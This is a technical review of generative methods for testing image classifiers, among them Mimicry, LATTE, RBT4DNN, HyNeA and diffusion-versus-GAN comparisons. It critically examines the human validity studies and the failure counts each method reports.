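Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, found that many papers on unrestricted attacks either omit image quality or rely on automatic scores that predict human perception poorly. They propose a definition with three separate conditions for an altered image $x'$ of a correctly classified photograph $x$. Let $h(x)$ be the label that people most often choose for $x$. The conditions are:

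1. The alteration leaves this label unchanged: $h(x') = h(x)$.
2. The classifier gives $x'$ a label other than $h(x')$.
3. People's average ratings of how real the altered and the original images look differ by at most a tolerance $\Delta$.

A tester needs the first two conditions but usually not the third, since a valid image does not have to look real. The first condition is slightly too weak for a tester. If 40% of people call an image a wolf, 35% call it a husky and the rest call it something else, the image counts as a wolf under this condition, but it is too ambiguous to be valid.

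Fazlija and colleagues then ran a much larger human study than AdvDiff's, with 346 people and six attacks. Three of the attacks changed colours, and three used diffusion models, including DiffAttack and the content-based attack. Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones from "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2). The researchers tested statistically whether the ratings for real and altered photographs were within 0.2 points of each other, because failing to find a difference would not show that the ratings were similar.

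All six attacks failed the test. The classifier had been adversarially trained against small pixel changes, so the attacks may have needed more visible changes than they would against an ordinary network. Still, the result is strong evidence against the common claim that diffusion makes these edits imperceptible. Pan, Chen and Zhang (2025) also write in *DiffAdvMAP* that such images could look more natural.

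The participants judged whether each photograph looked modified but were not asked what it showed. The study therefore measures the third condition but not the first. The same survey design could test the first condition if participants chose a class for each image from a list that included "none of these".

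## Steering test images towards a decision boundary, 2024–2026

While attackers moved to diffusion models, software engineers looked for better ways to steer GANs and VAEs. Several of their newer tools steer images towards a decision boundary, where a classifier's two highest scores are equal and its prediction switches from one class to another. DeepJanus, which traces a frontier of behaviours, and SINVAD had already searched for images near such boundaries, but neither used the classifier's scores to choose which class to steer towards.

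*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) introduced Mimicry, which uses a classifier's scores to steer test images towards a decision boundary. If the classifier gives a handwritten 5 a score of 0.90 and most of the remainder goes to 6, the boundary with 6 is probably the nearest one, so Mimicry makes the 5 more like a 6.

### Mixing in the likeliest wrong class

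Mimicry uses a class-conditional StyleGAN trained on the same data as the classifier under test. It needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients. The search works as follows:

1. Generate an image of the chosen class and keep its style code $w_0$. If the classifier gives the image another label, discard it and draw again.
2. Find the class with the second-highest score, and generate an image of that class, with style code $w_g$.
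3. Choose a random weight between 0 and 1 for each layer of the generator, and use these weights to mix the two codes. Start with many such sets of weights.
4. Generate an image from each mixed code and classify it.
5. Score each set of weights on two objectives, breed new sets from the best ones with a genetic algorithm, and return to step 4.

For layer $l$ with weight $\kappa_l$, the mixed code is

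$$w'_l = \kappa_l\, w_{0,l} + (1 - \kappa_l)\, w_{g,l}$$

If one number in an early layer's code is 0.8 for the seed and −0.4 for the target, a seed weight of 0.7 gives a mixed value of $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times (-0.4) = 0.44$. A weight of 1 in the last layers would keep the seed's colours. Mimicry can therefore give a blue car some of the shape of a white truck while keeping it blue, which SINVAD's single latent vector doesn't allow.

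The first objective measures how evenly the classifier is torn between the two classes:

$$\frac{|\sigma_1 - \sigma_2|}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the score for the seed's class and $\sigma_2$ is the highest score for any other class. Lower values are better. Scores of 0.52 and 0.41 give 0.12, and scores of 0.48 and 0.47 give 0.01. Dividing by the sum penalises images that resemble neither class, so scores of 0.10 and 0.09 give 0.05, even though they are as close together as 0.48 and 0.47. The target class can change during the search if a third class scores higher than the original target.

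The second objective rewards sets of weights that differ from those of the previous generation. It compares the weights rather than the images, so two very different sets may still produce similar images. On CIFAR-10, this objective pushed many weights towards 0 or 1, so the corresponding layers came almost entirely from one image or the other. Without it, the weights were more evenly spread.

### What people saw at the boundary

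Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with SINVAD and DeepJanus on five datasets, generating ten images per class and allowing up to 15,000 predictions for each. They used only the first ten classes of ImageNet, and omitted DeepJanus on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because it has no input model for those datasets.

Mimicry's images were the closest to the boundary on every dataset, although its lead over SINVAD on MNIST could be due to chance (p = 0.283). Weißl and colleagues put the advantage at up to 25 times in the abstract of the journal version, published in October 2025. Mimicry's images also usually stayed near a boundary of the seed's class. That class dropped out of the classifier's top two for at most 7% of them, compared with 30% of SINVAD's images on CIFAR-10 and 59% on ImageNet.

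SINVAD might do better on those two datasets with other settings. When its search stalls, it makes smaller mutations and eventually stops, and on both datasets it stopped after the shortest possible run. It was also much faster than Mimicry, taking 3 to 5 seconds for 15,000 iterations on the small images, compared with about 80 seconds for Mimicry.

About 20 people per dataset then judged ten images from each tool. They ticked every class they could recognise, or "Not applicable" if they recognised none. An image counted as valid for a participant if they recognised any of the dataset's classes in it.

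| Dataset | Tool | Saw the seed's class | Saw the target class | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mimicry | 46% | 42% | 97% |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 36% | 27% | 79% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 69% | 9% | 83% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mimicry | 42% | 28% | 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST | SINVAD | 27% | 21% | 76% |
| Fashion-MNIST | DeepJanus | 27% | 21% | 82% |
| SVHN | Mimicry | 24% | 33% | 87% |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 13% | 23% | 67% |
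| SVHN | DeepJanus | 33% | 8% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 47% | 9% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | SINVAD | 26% | 12% | 59% |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 19% | 6% | 71% |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 24% | 6% | 71% |

Mimicry had the highest validity on four datasets and nearly tied with SINVAD on ImageNet. The journal abstract's claim of up to 36% higher validity matches the relative difference on CIFAR-10, where the rates were 80% and 59%. The validity standard is looser than Riccio and Tonella's, because an image would still count as valid if someone ticked both 5 and 6, even though they couldn't confidently label it.

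On MNIST, people saw the seed's class in Mimicry's images about as often as the target class. The classifier's border between two digits therefore seems to lie roughly where people would put it, which is a good sign for the classifier. But many of these images, like some of SINVAD's digits, are too ambiguous to be good tests. DeepJanus's images kept the seed's label more often on both MNIST and SVHN.

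The CIFAR-10 images are more interesting to a tester because people saw the seed's class five times as often as the target class, while the classifier's scores were split between the two. This suggests that the classifier had low confidence on pictures that people could recognise, which is plausible because its test accuracy was only 81%. The study doesn't report which of the judged images the classifier got wrong, so it gives no rate of true misclassifications.

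On ImageNet, people usually named neither of the two classes, even when they recognised something. Weißl and colleagues think that mixing two animals can produce an unfamiliar one, whereas SINVAD mostly blurs the original photograph and leaves enough of it to recognise. The choice of classes probably contributed too, since the ten include three sharks and two rays, which many people would confuse in real photographs. With only ten images per tool, a few odd pictures could also change any of these percentages considerably.

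### Truncation

StyleGAN draws some style codes better than others. Codes near the average resemble many that the generator met in training, while those far away more often produce malformed pictures. Truncation, a standard setting in modern GANs, pulls every code towards the average code $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w)$$

With $\psi = 1$ the code stays the same, and with $\psi = 0$ every code becomes the average. For example, if the average is $\bar w = (0.2, -0.1)$ and the code is $w = (1.2, -0.9)$, the difference between them is $(1.0, -0.8)$. At $\psi = 0.6$ this difference shrinks to $(0.6, -0.48)$, and adding it to the average gives the new code, $(0.8, -0.58)$.

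The formula also shows why truncation reduces variety. For any two codes $w_1$ and $w_2$, the average cancels out:

$$w'_1 - w'_2 = \psi\,(w_1 - w_2)$$

At $\psi = 0.6$, every pair of codes is therefore exactly 40% closer together. The images don't necessarily become 40% more alike, because the generator isn't linear.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied how truncation affects test images. They kept Mimicry's generators but replaced its genetic search with a simpler one. The new search truncates the codes of the seed and a rival class to the same $\psi$, then uses binary search to find the smallest amount of the rival code that changes the prediction. The resulting image must stay very similar to the truncated seed, and the two images form a frontier pair.

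A second method, called first-flip, lowers $\psi$ step by step from 1, without mixing anything in, and stops as soon as the prediction changes. In one case, an image that people couldn't accept as the intended digit became acceptable at $\psi = 0.55$, where the classifier began to misclassify it.

Merabishvili and colleagues collected 25 pairs for each setting. For each pair, two assessors saw the image with the changed prediction and the seed's class, and were asked "Is this image a valid example of this class?" The question covers both validity and label preservation. Since the classifier's prediction had changed for every image shown, each accepted image is a true misclassification. But telling the assessors the intended class may have made them more lenient than an open question would.

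The table gives the share of accepted images. The diversity column gives the average LPIPS distance between accepted images, where a higher value means the images are more varied. In the adaptive setting, the tool lowers $\psi$ for each seed only until the image passes an automatic check.

| Setting | MNIST accepted | MNIST diversity | Fashion-MNIST accepted | Fashion-MNIST diversity | CIFAR-10 accepted | CIFAR-10 diversity |
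|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 44% | 0.194 | 92% | 0.240 | 52% | 0.424 |
| ψ = 0.9 | 48% | 0.224 | 96% | 0.236 | 52% | 0.404 |
| ψ = 0.8 | 64% | 0.215 | 100% | 0.173 | 64% | 0.400 |
| ψ = 0.7 | 56% | 0.190 | 100% | 0.203 | 60% | 0.406 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 80% | 0.152 | 96% | 0.166 | 68% | 0.383 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 68% | 0.143 | 100% | 0.170 | 64% | 0.338 |
| Adaptive | 60% | 0.252 | 88% | 0.214 | 52% | 0.421 |
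| First-flip | 76% | 0.156 | 100% | 0.227 | 64% | 0.386 |

On MNIST, the accepted share rose from 44% without truncation to 80% at $\psi = 0.6$, while diversity fell by about a fifth. The search allows little change after truncation, so many of the rejected digits were probably badly drawn from the start, and truncation helps by improving the seeds.

These percentages come from very few images. The 44% is 11 of 25 (95% confidence interval about 27% to 63%), and the 80% is 20 of 25 (about 61% to 91%). The difference is probably real, although $\psi = 0.6$ also stands out because it was the best of several settings. The dip at $\psi = 0.7$ is a difference of two images. On CIFAR-10, the improvement from 52% to 68% is four images and could easily be chance. On Fashion-MNIST, people accepted nearly all images even without truncation, so truncation could improve little and mainly reduced variety.

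Truncation also reduced the number of seeds the search needed on MNIST. Dividing the published counts gives 46 seeds per accepted failure without truncation, 23 at $\psi = 0.6$ and 11 with the adaptive setting. Of the 15 failures accepted with the adaptive setting, 12 came from seeds that the automatic check had rejected at $\psi = 1$. First-flip needed the fewest seeds per accepted failure on Fashion-MNIST, about four, but not on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

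First-flip's success is a little puzzling, because moving a code towards the average should make a digit more typical and easier to classify. One possible reason is that the average covers all ten classes, in which case truncation would also weaken whatever distinguishes a 5 from the other digits, and some changed predictions would be justified. But the assessors accepted 76% of first-flip's digits, so this can't explain most of them.

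### One step in many directions

Mimicry improves each image over many rounds. LATTE, the tool that Duan and colleagues introduced in 2026, takes one step and doesn't consult the classifier on the way. Its generator is a VQ-VAE, a VAE with a learned codebook. LATTE works as follows:

1. Encode a correctly classified seed as $z_{\text{seed}}$.
2. Choose another class at random, then a random image of that class, and encode it as $z_{\text{anchor}}$. This second code is the anchor.
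3. Move three tenths of the way from the seed to the anchor.
4. Quantise the result, which means replacing each latent vector with the nearest of 512 codebook entries.
5. Decode it into an image, and repeat from step 2 with a new anchor.

If the number of tenths is $E$, step 3 gives

$$z = z_{\text{seed}} + \frac{E}{10}\,(z_{\text{anchor}} - z_{\text{seed}})$$

If the vectors were single numbers, a seed of 0.2 and an anchor of 1.2 would give 0.5 for $E = 3$. If the nearest codebook entry were 0.4, the decoder would receive 0.4 instead of 0.5.

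Duan and colleagues say that quantisation keeps the images close to real data. It ensures that the decoder receives only entries it has learned to use, but not that neighbouring entries fit together, so the resulting image could still be unlike real data.

The comparison used 100 seeds per dataset. The table shows results for one of the two classifiers tested on each dataset. Semantic drift measures how far an image has moved from its seed. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two images' features, as computed by DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network.

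| Dataset and classifier | Measure | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-4 | Failures | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
| MNIST | Semantic drift | 0.135 | 0.159 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | Failures | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| CIFAR-10 | Semantic drift | 0.124 | 0.142 | 0.103 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | Failures | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |
| ImageNet | Semantic drift | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.066 |

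LATTE reported the most failures with the least drift, and found at least one failure for every seed. It was also the fastest, taking 9 seconds on MNIST compared with 38 for Mimicry, because it can process many images at once without waiting for the classifier's outputs.

These counts are hard to convert into failure rates because the paper describes the budget both as 10,000 images per seed and as 10,000 in total. LATTE's MNIST rate is therefore either about 0.3% or about 30%. For LeNet-5, another MNIST classifier, the paper gives 2,875 failures in one place and over 4,300 in another, apparently for the same setting. The comparison also favours LATTE in one respect, since Mimicry searches for images that balance two scores, and these may fall on either side of the boundary.

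### When every changed prediction is a failure

LATTE reports a failure whenever the classifier predicts a different class for the new image than for the seed. Duan and colleagues write that such changes are "not interpreted as definitive semantic errors" but as signs that the classifier is too sensitive. That interpretation holds only if the new image still shows the same thing as the seed, which the method doesn't check.

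At $E = 10$, the code has reached the anchor. If the VQ-VAE reproduces the anchor well, the new image is an ordinary picture from another class, and LATTE would count a perfect classifier's correct label as a failure every time. At $E = 0$, the same classifier would have no failures. The correct label changes somewhere in between, so the failure count would rise even for a classifier that makes no mistakes. Duan and colleagues noticed that images beyond $E = 5$ became increasingly like the anchor, and chose $E = 3$ because the failure count levelled off around that value while drift kept growing.

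Low drift is some evidence that the images have not changed class. But Duan and colleagues report no human labels, and a drift of 0.112 is hard to interpret on its own. They could have compared it with the distance between two ordinary 5s, and between a 5 and a similar-looking 6. If many pairs of different digits are less than 0.112 apart, a drift that low doesn't rule out a changed label. This may be a problem on MNIST, because its images look very different from the photographs on which general vision networks usually train.

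LATTE's measure of variety has the same weakness. It counts how many different wrong classes the classifier returns for each seed. LATTE moves every seed towards all the other classes, so images that actually turned into those classes would also raise the score.

The generator alone may change some predictions, as Kang and colleagues found when they passed photographs through a VAE without any search. Duan and colleagues varied $E$ from 1 to 5, but a run at $E = 0$, which only encodes, quantises and decodes the seed, would have shown how many failures the VQ-VAE causes by itself.

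In a second experiment, LATTE counted disagreements between two classifiers instead, as CIT4DNN does. The two MNIST classifiers disagreed on 27.6% of LATTE's 10,000 generated images, whereas their error rates imply that they disagree on at most 2.3% of real test digits. LATTE is clearly good at reaching regions where classifiers are unreliable, but the gap is so large that many of its images are probably ambiguous to people too.

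### Attacks without a distance limit

Both groups distinguish their work from adversarial attacks, and neither includes an attack in its comparisons. Duan and colleagues say that attacks typically search for minimal, often imperceptible changes to the input within a fixed limit and are judged by how often they succeed, whereas testing searches for many different failures within a fixed budget. Weißl and colleagues say that adversarial testing makes minor changes to existing images, while functional testing creates new, valid ones. They consider a direct comparison inappropriate.

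This distinction works for perturbation-based attacks but not for Song and colleagues' attack, which also creates new images and has no distance limit. Poursaeed and colleagues changed the style codes of a StyleGAN layer by layer five years before Mimicry, and called the results unrestricted adversarial examples. Their method would have been an obvious comparison for Mimicry, although it needs the classifier's gradients. LATTE takes a fixed step towards each anchor and emphasises low drift, so it is in some ways closer to an attack with a distance limit than their method is.

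Mimicry looks for images on which two scores balance, whereas an attacker usually wants a confident mistake. Testers also usually care more than attackers about variety. However, Song and colleagues were stricter about the correct label, because they asked people to confirm it, while LATTE requires only that the prediction has changed.

### Tests from written requirements

Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, get the expected answer from a written requirement instead of a seed. Each requirement has a precondition, which describes what the image shows, and a postcondition, which limits what the network may do. They wrote 23 of these for four datasets, including the following:

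| Dataset | If the image shows | The network shall |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | A very thick 7 | Label it as 7 |
| CelebA-HQ faces | A person wearing eyeglasses and a hat | Report eyeglasses |
| Simulated driving | A vehicle in the same lane, in front and within 10 metres | Not accelerate |
| ImageNet | A single real animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs | Name some kind of bird |

The driving rule comes from Virginia's traffic code, which forbids following another vehicle too closely. Mozumder and colleagues made the precondition narrower than the law's and the postcondition more lenient, since the car doesn't have to brake, so any network that violates the requirement also violates the law. The bird rule is also lenient, because it accepts any of 59 bird classes.

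To generate the images, the tool first labels the training data with the terms used in the requirements. For digits, a program measures thickness, slant and height. For driving scenes, the tool uses a graph of the vehicles and lanes, and for other photographs, it asks a model yes-or-no questions about them. It then fine-tunes Flux, a large text-to-image model, on the training images that meet a precondition. The fine-tuning trains only a small set of added weights and takes about 60 to 90 minutes per requirement. Without this step, Flux produced less suitable pictures, with the camera at varying heights or cars driving in the wrong direction.

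The tool draws random images that should meet the precondition and checks the network's output against the postcondition. Because it doesn't search for failures, it finds rare mistakes less efficiently than a search would, but it also avoids the risk of a search exploiting the generator's errors.

On the three datasets in the main experiment, 91.9% of the images met their preconditions, according to classifiers trained to recognise each term. The average for driving scenes was 82.3%. The tests produced failures for 17 of 19 requirements, and Mozumder and colleagues report false positive rates below 11.5%.

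That last figure is a share of all tests rather than of the failures, so it understates how often a failure was a false alarm. One requirement was that the car should accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. The network failed 11.3% of these tests. The researchers looked at 30 of the failures, and all were false alarms, because a vehicle was too close in front and the network was right not to accelerate. The reported false positive rate is still 11.3%.

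The cause was in the fine-tuning data, which included scenes with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead. The model had apparently not learned the difference between near and far. After the researchers removed those scenes and retrained it, only one of 1,000 tests failed, and that image didn't meet the precondition either.

Other failures revealed a problem with the requirement. The network often didn't slow down for a red light, but in those images the light was far down the road. Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding a distance, such as 25 metres, to the requirement.

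On ImageNet, three classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests. When all three misclassified an insect, the most common labels were "cardoon" and "daisy", and one such picture shows a moth sitting on a daisy. The precondition requires a single animal but doesn't exclude a large flower, so "daisy" is arguably a correct label too. One classifier tended to label insects as ticks, which is a clearer mistake because ticks have eight legs. The estimated false positive rate for the insect tests was 2.3%. At most 6.3% of the tests failed, so if this rate is again a share of all tests, more than a third of the reported failures were false alarms.

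## Comparing generators by human judgement, 2024–2025

Mimicry, SINVAD and LATTE differ in both their searches and their generators, so comparing them can't show whether a difference in results comes from the search or the generator. Maryam and colleagues kept one search and changed only the generator, using a VAE, a class-conditional GAN and Stable Diffusion. They then had people label every image the classifier got wrong. The study appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in the proceedings of ICST, a software testing conference, in April 2025.

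### One search, three generators

The search is a genetic algorithm that lowers the confidence margin. It starts from a seed to which the classifier gives the expected label and makes 25 copies of the seed's latent vector, adding different random noise to each. In each round, it keeps the ten vectors with the lowest margins and makes 15 new ones by crossover and mutation, as SINVAD does. It limits every latent value to the range observed during the generator's training, to avoid unrealistic images. The search stops at the first misclassified image or after 250 rounds.

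The researchers started the noise at either one ten-thousandth (the small step) or one thousandth (the large step) of the range of a generator's latent values. The search doubles the step after each round without improvement and resets it to the starting value once the margin falls again. Four doublings in a row make the small step bigger than the large step's starting value, so the two settings differ less in hard searches than they appear to.

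The five tasks were MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, CIFAR-10 objects, ImageNet teddy bears, and ImageNet pizzas. Classifier accuracy ranged from 99.46% on MNIST to 75.00% on ImageNet. Each generator supplied 100 seeds per task. The VAE's seeds were encoded test images with known labels, while the GAN and the diffusion model started from random vectors and a requested class.

On Mechanical Turk, 364 people labelled the misclassified images, with two people per image. They could choose a class or answer that the image showed none of the task's classes. An image counted as valid if both people chose a class. This is looser than requiring a confident label, because one person could see a 5 and the other a 6.

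### From 100 seeds to true misclassifications

The table follows the 100 seeds through each stage for three of the tasks, using the large step. The last column counts true misclassifications.

| Task | Generator | Correctly classified seeds | Misclassified after search | Valid | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| MNIST | GAN | 99 | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 35 | 12 |
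| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 39 | 12 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 85 | 71 | 23 |
| Teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 82 | 46 |

The search changed the prediction for nearly every seed, so the number of misclassified images hardly distinguishes the generators. They differ in how many images they lost before and after the search. On CIFAR-10, the GAN lost 31 seeds before the search because the classifier did not assign them the requested class. People then rejected or disputed 47 of the other 69 images, and 17 of the 22 valid images had changed class. The diffusion model lost a smaller share of its images at each of these three stages.

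Maryam and colleagues counted 37 preserved labels for diffusion models and 5 for GANs on CIFAR-10, a ratio of about seven. They write that diffusion models preserved up to 32 times as many labels, but 32 is the difference between the two counts.

The VAE did badly on complex images mainly because it had few usable seeds. The CIFAR-10 classifier is 86% accurate, but it correctly classified only 39 of the 100 test images after the VAE had encoded and decoded them. Kang and colleagues had found a similar loss when they passed photographs through a VAE without any search.

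On MNIST the order reverses, with the GAN producing 42 true misclassifications and the diffusion model 12. Maryam and colleagues suggest that small, simple images give the diffusion process too little information, and note that Stable Diffusion was originally trained on colour images and had to adapt to grey ones. The first stage supports the idea that the diffusion model never learned to draw digits very well. The MNIST classifier almost never misclassifies a real digit, yet it rejected 13 of the diffusion model's 100 seeds and only one of the GAN's.

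The size of the latent vector may matter too. Stable Diffusion uses 16,384 numbers for every task, about 20 times the number of pixels in an MNIST image, while the GAN uses 100. A digit has few properties to vary, so many of the search's changes to the larger vector may only make the digit messier.

### Larger steps

The next table gives the number of true misclassifications for each step size.

| Task | VAE, small | VAE, large | GAN, small | GAN, large | Diffusion, small | Diffusion, large |
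|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 36 | 5 | 42 | 6 | 12 |
| SVHN | 7 | 8 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 29 | 37 |
| Teddy bear | 9 | 9 | 23 | 23 | 39 | 46 |
| Pizza | 21 | 15 | 36 | 44 | 65 | 63 |

On MNIST, small steps changed the prediction for only four of the VAE's 99 usable seeds and eight of the GAN's after 250 rounds. Nearly all the searches with large steps succeeded, and they needed fewer rounds on every task. Maryam and colleagues conclude that larger steps speed up the search without making the images less valid or less likely to keep their labels.

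That fits most of the table, but not the diffusion model's house numbers. There, the large step raised the number of misclassified images from 66 to 95 but reduced true misclassifications from 15 to 4. Since the search stops at the first misclassified image, a large step may skip a badly written 5 and land on a different digit. For house numbers, the diffusion model was therefore the best generator with small steps, and the GAN was best with large ones. Neither step size gave more than 15 true misclassifications from 100 seeds.

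A step of the same fraction of the latent range may change the image more in one generator than in another. On MNIST, the small step changed the prediction for 51% of the diffusion model's usable seeds but only 8% of the GAN's. Some of the differences between generators at a given setting may therefore come from how the steps were scaled.

### The price of a diffusion model

On the same graphics card, the GAN generated a CIFAR-10 image in 1.7 milliseconds, while the diffusion model took 1.9 seconds, about 1,100 times as long. The diffusion model needed an average of 14 rounds compared with the GAN's 26, but this hardly reduces the gap.

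If each round generates 25 images one after another, a search took about 11 minutes with the diffusion model and one second with the GAN. The diffusion model produced 37 true misclassifications, with an average of about 26 minutes of searching for each, and the GAN produced five, with an average of about 15 seconds. So a tester with unlimited seeds would find true misclassifications much faster with the GAN, even on the dataset where it did worst.

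On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model saves human time instead. People have to look at about 14 of the GAN's failures to find one true misclassification, but only two or three of the diffusion model's. On MNIST, the diffusion model is slower and produces more false alarms.

Training time can instead favour Stable Diffusion. The ImageNet GAN took 15 days to train, while adapting Stable Diffusion took 30 minutes per task. But that figure excludes Stable Diffusion's original training, which others had already done.

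### What else differed between the generators

The main weakness of the comparison is that the generators differed in more than type. The VAEs and GANs were trained on the same images as the classifier under test, whereas the researchers fine-tuned a Stable Diffusion model that had already been trained on a huge collection of other images. Its lead on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may come from that extra data as much as from the diffusion process. The CIFAR-10 GAN was also a small convolutional network, much simpler than the StyleGAN that Mimicry uses. The study therefore compares three generators that a tester could realistically obtain, but it is weaker evidence about the three types in general.

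Some of the Stable Diffusion pictures may have changed class because Maryam and colleagues lowered the guidance scale, rather than because the search found a weakness in the classifier. This scale controls how strongly the prompt influences the picture. They set it to 3.5 for the seeds and 1.4 during the search, aiming to preserve labels, but by their own description a lower value loosens the connection to the prompt.

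The human labels are also incomplete, because people saw only the misclassified images. Nobody confirmed that the seeds from the GAN and the diffusion model showed the requested class. In a study by Dunn and colleagues, human checkers rejected 28% of such seeds. Some images that seem to have changed class during the search may therefore never have shown the requested class.

Maryam and colleagues write that they excluded images on which the two people disagreed, but their percentages are shares of all the misclassified images. A disputed image therefore lowers the validity rate as much as a rejected one, and the 52 MNIST images from the diffusion model that did not count as valid could be mostly rejected or mostly disputed. Riccio and Tonella removed disputed images from the total, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

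### Adding an attack tool

Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues compared four existing tools in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025). DeepHunter and DeepFault alter existing pixels, while SINVAD and AdvGAN use learned generators. SINVAD searches a VAE's latent space. AdvGAN is an attack tool, which is unusual in a testing study. Its GAN produces a perturbation that the tool adds to an existing image, so it is not an unrestricted attack like Song and colleagues'.

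The researchers used ten groups of 100 correctly classified test images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as seeds. They recorded the share of seeds with at least one failure and the share of all generated images that failed. They measured naturalness by the LPIPS distance between each generated image and its seed, treating a lower distance as more natural.

| Dataset | Tool | Seeds with a failure | Generated images that failed | LPIPS |
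|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AdvGAN | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.12 |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | AdvGAN | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | SINVAD | 52.3% | 80.2% | 0.56 |
| ImageNet | AdvGAN | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.30 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.94 |

By these scores, AdvGAN was better than SINVAD on the two simpler datasets. DeepFault had the highest failure rate on CIFAR-10, at 90%, but only 1% on MNIST. Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that the best tool depends on the dataset and that tools causing more failures tend to produce less natural images.

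SINVAD's perfect score on ImageNet shows that a high failure rate does not mean the generated images are valid. Its VAE could not handle large photographs and produced invalid images, including black ones. The classifier gave them other labels, so every one counted as a success. Mzoughi and colleagues describe the images as invalid, but ranking by score alone would have put SINVAD first. They recommend a VAE with a learned codebook, the type LATTE later used.

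A changed label is harder to notice than a black image. None of the scores depends on what the new image shows, and the researchers did not have people label the images. When Riccio and Tonella had people label SINVAD's MNIST images, 58% were true misclassifications. If that rate applied here, SINVAD would have found a true misclassification for only about half of the seeds, not 89%.

LPIPS measures distance from the seed, so it doesn't fill this gap. It is also a doubtful measure of naturalness, since a natural photograph of the same dog in another pose could get a poor score. Using LPIPS therefore favours AdvGAN, which keeps most of the original image, over a tool that generates a new one.

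The diversity score has a similar problem. It is the standard deviation of the sizes of the changes, so a tool that made a hundred different changes of equal size would score zero, while one that made the same kind of change with varying strength would score well.

The study's timings also depend on how many seeds a tester runs with the same trained model. SINVAD took 57.6 seconds per MNIST image, mainly because the average included VAE training time and covered only ten seeds. With thousands of seeds, training would add very little time per image.

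### Diffusion with gradients

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, in *GIFTbench*, turned their search framework into a reusable tool, and a later study used its diffusion version as a baseline. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) introduced HyNeA, which attaches a trainable copy of part of the diffusion model to the original and leaves the original's weights and the starting noise unchanged. For each test, HyNeA trains the copy to make the classifier return a chosen wrong class while keeping the pixels close to the first image. Unlike the genetic search, it needs the classifier's gradients.

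On ImageNet, with a WideResNet classifier, HyNeA needed an average of 25 classifier evaluations per test, compared with 700 for GIFTbench and about 2,500 for Mimicry. Its advantage in running time was much smaller, because computing gradients through the diffusion process is slow. HyNeA took an average of 94 seconds, compared with 206 for GIFTbench and 109 for Mimicry.

People judged whether each image still contained the original class. On average, they accepted 79% of the images from HyNeA, 46% from GIFTbench and 29% from Mimicry. The order is plausible, since HyNeA explicitly limits changes to the image. But the study had only 20 usable responses, and agreement between raters was modest (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 1 is perfect). The HyNeA and Mimicry images covered ten classes, while GIFTbench supplied only two images of pizza and two of teddy bears.

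In the original benchmark, people confirmed 63 of the diffusion model's 73 pizza failures and 46 of its 87 teddy bear failures with the large step. A rate of 46% on four images is too uncertain to contradict those results. Weissl and colleagues also replaced Mimicry's objectives with their own, so the comparison doesn't show how well Mimicry finds the balanced scores it was built for.

### Do the same failures occur on real photographs?

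All these counts are for generated images. Even if everyone agrees on an image's label, the classifier may have failed because of an artifact left by the generator that no photograph contains. The obvious check is to find photographs with the same content and see whether the classifier fails on them too.

Words make this easier, because a tester can type them into a search engine. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) generated pictures of a class with the text-to-image model Imagen and kept those that a ResNet-50 classifier misclassified. They used a captioning model to describe these failures, then generated more images from each description to see whether the failure rate rose. They also searched Google for 30 photographs matching each of four short descriptions.

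| Picture | Wrong label | Generated images with this label | Photographs with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Bee | 0.0014% | 0 of 30 |
| Fly on a flower | Bee | 0.72% | 2 of 30 |
| Crayfish | Chainlink fence | 0.00047% | 0 of 30 |
| Crayfish in a net | Chainlink fence | 1.73% | 4 of 30 |

Both failures recurred on real photographs, so they are not just products of Imagen. It is less certain that the flower and the net made them more common in the photographs. With 30 photographs per query, a rise from zero failures to two or four could easily be chance (p = 0.49 and 0.11 in a two-sided exact test). The second example is also debatable, because a photograph of a crayfish in a net does show something like a fence.

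Failure rates on generated images did not match those on real images. ResNet-50 misclassified 0.48% of the generated flies and 0.93% of the generated crayfish, but 8% and 18% of the real ones in the ImageNet test set. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen generates more typical examples than people photograph. Imagen can also overrepresent rare variants. About 9% of its crayfish were blue, compared with roughly one in 10,000 real crayfish.

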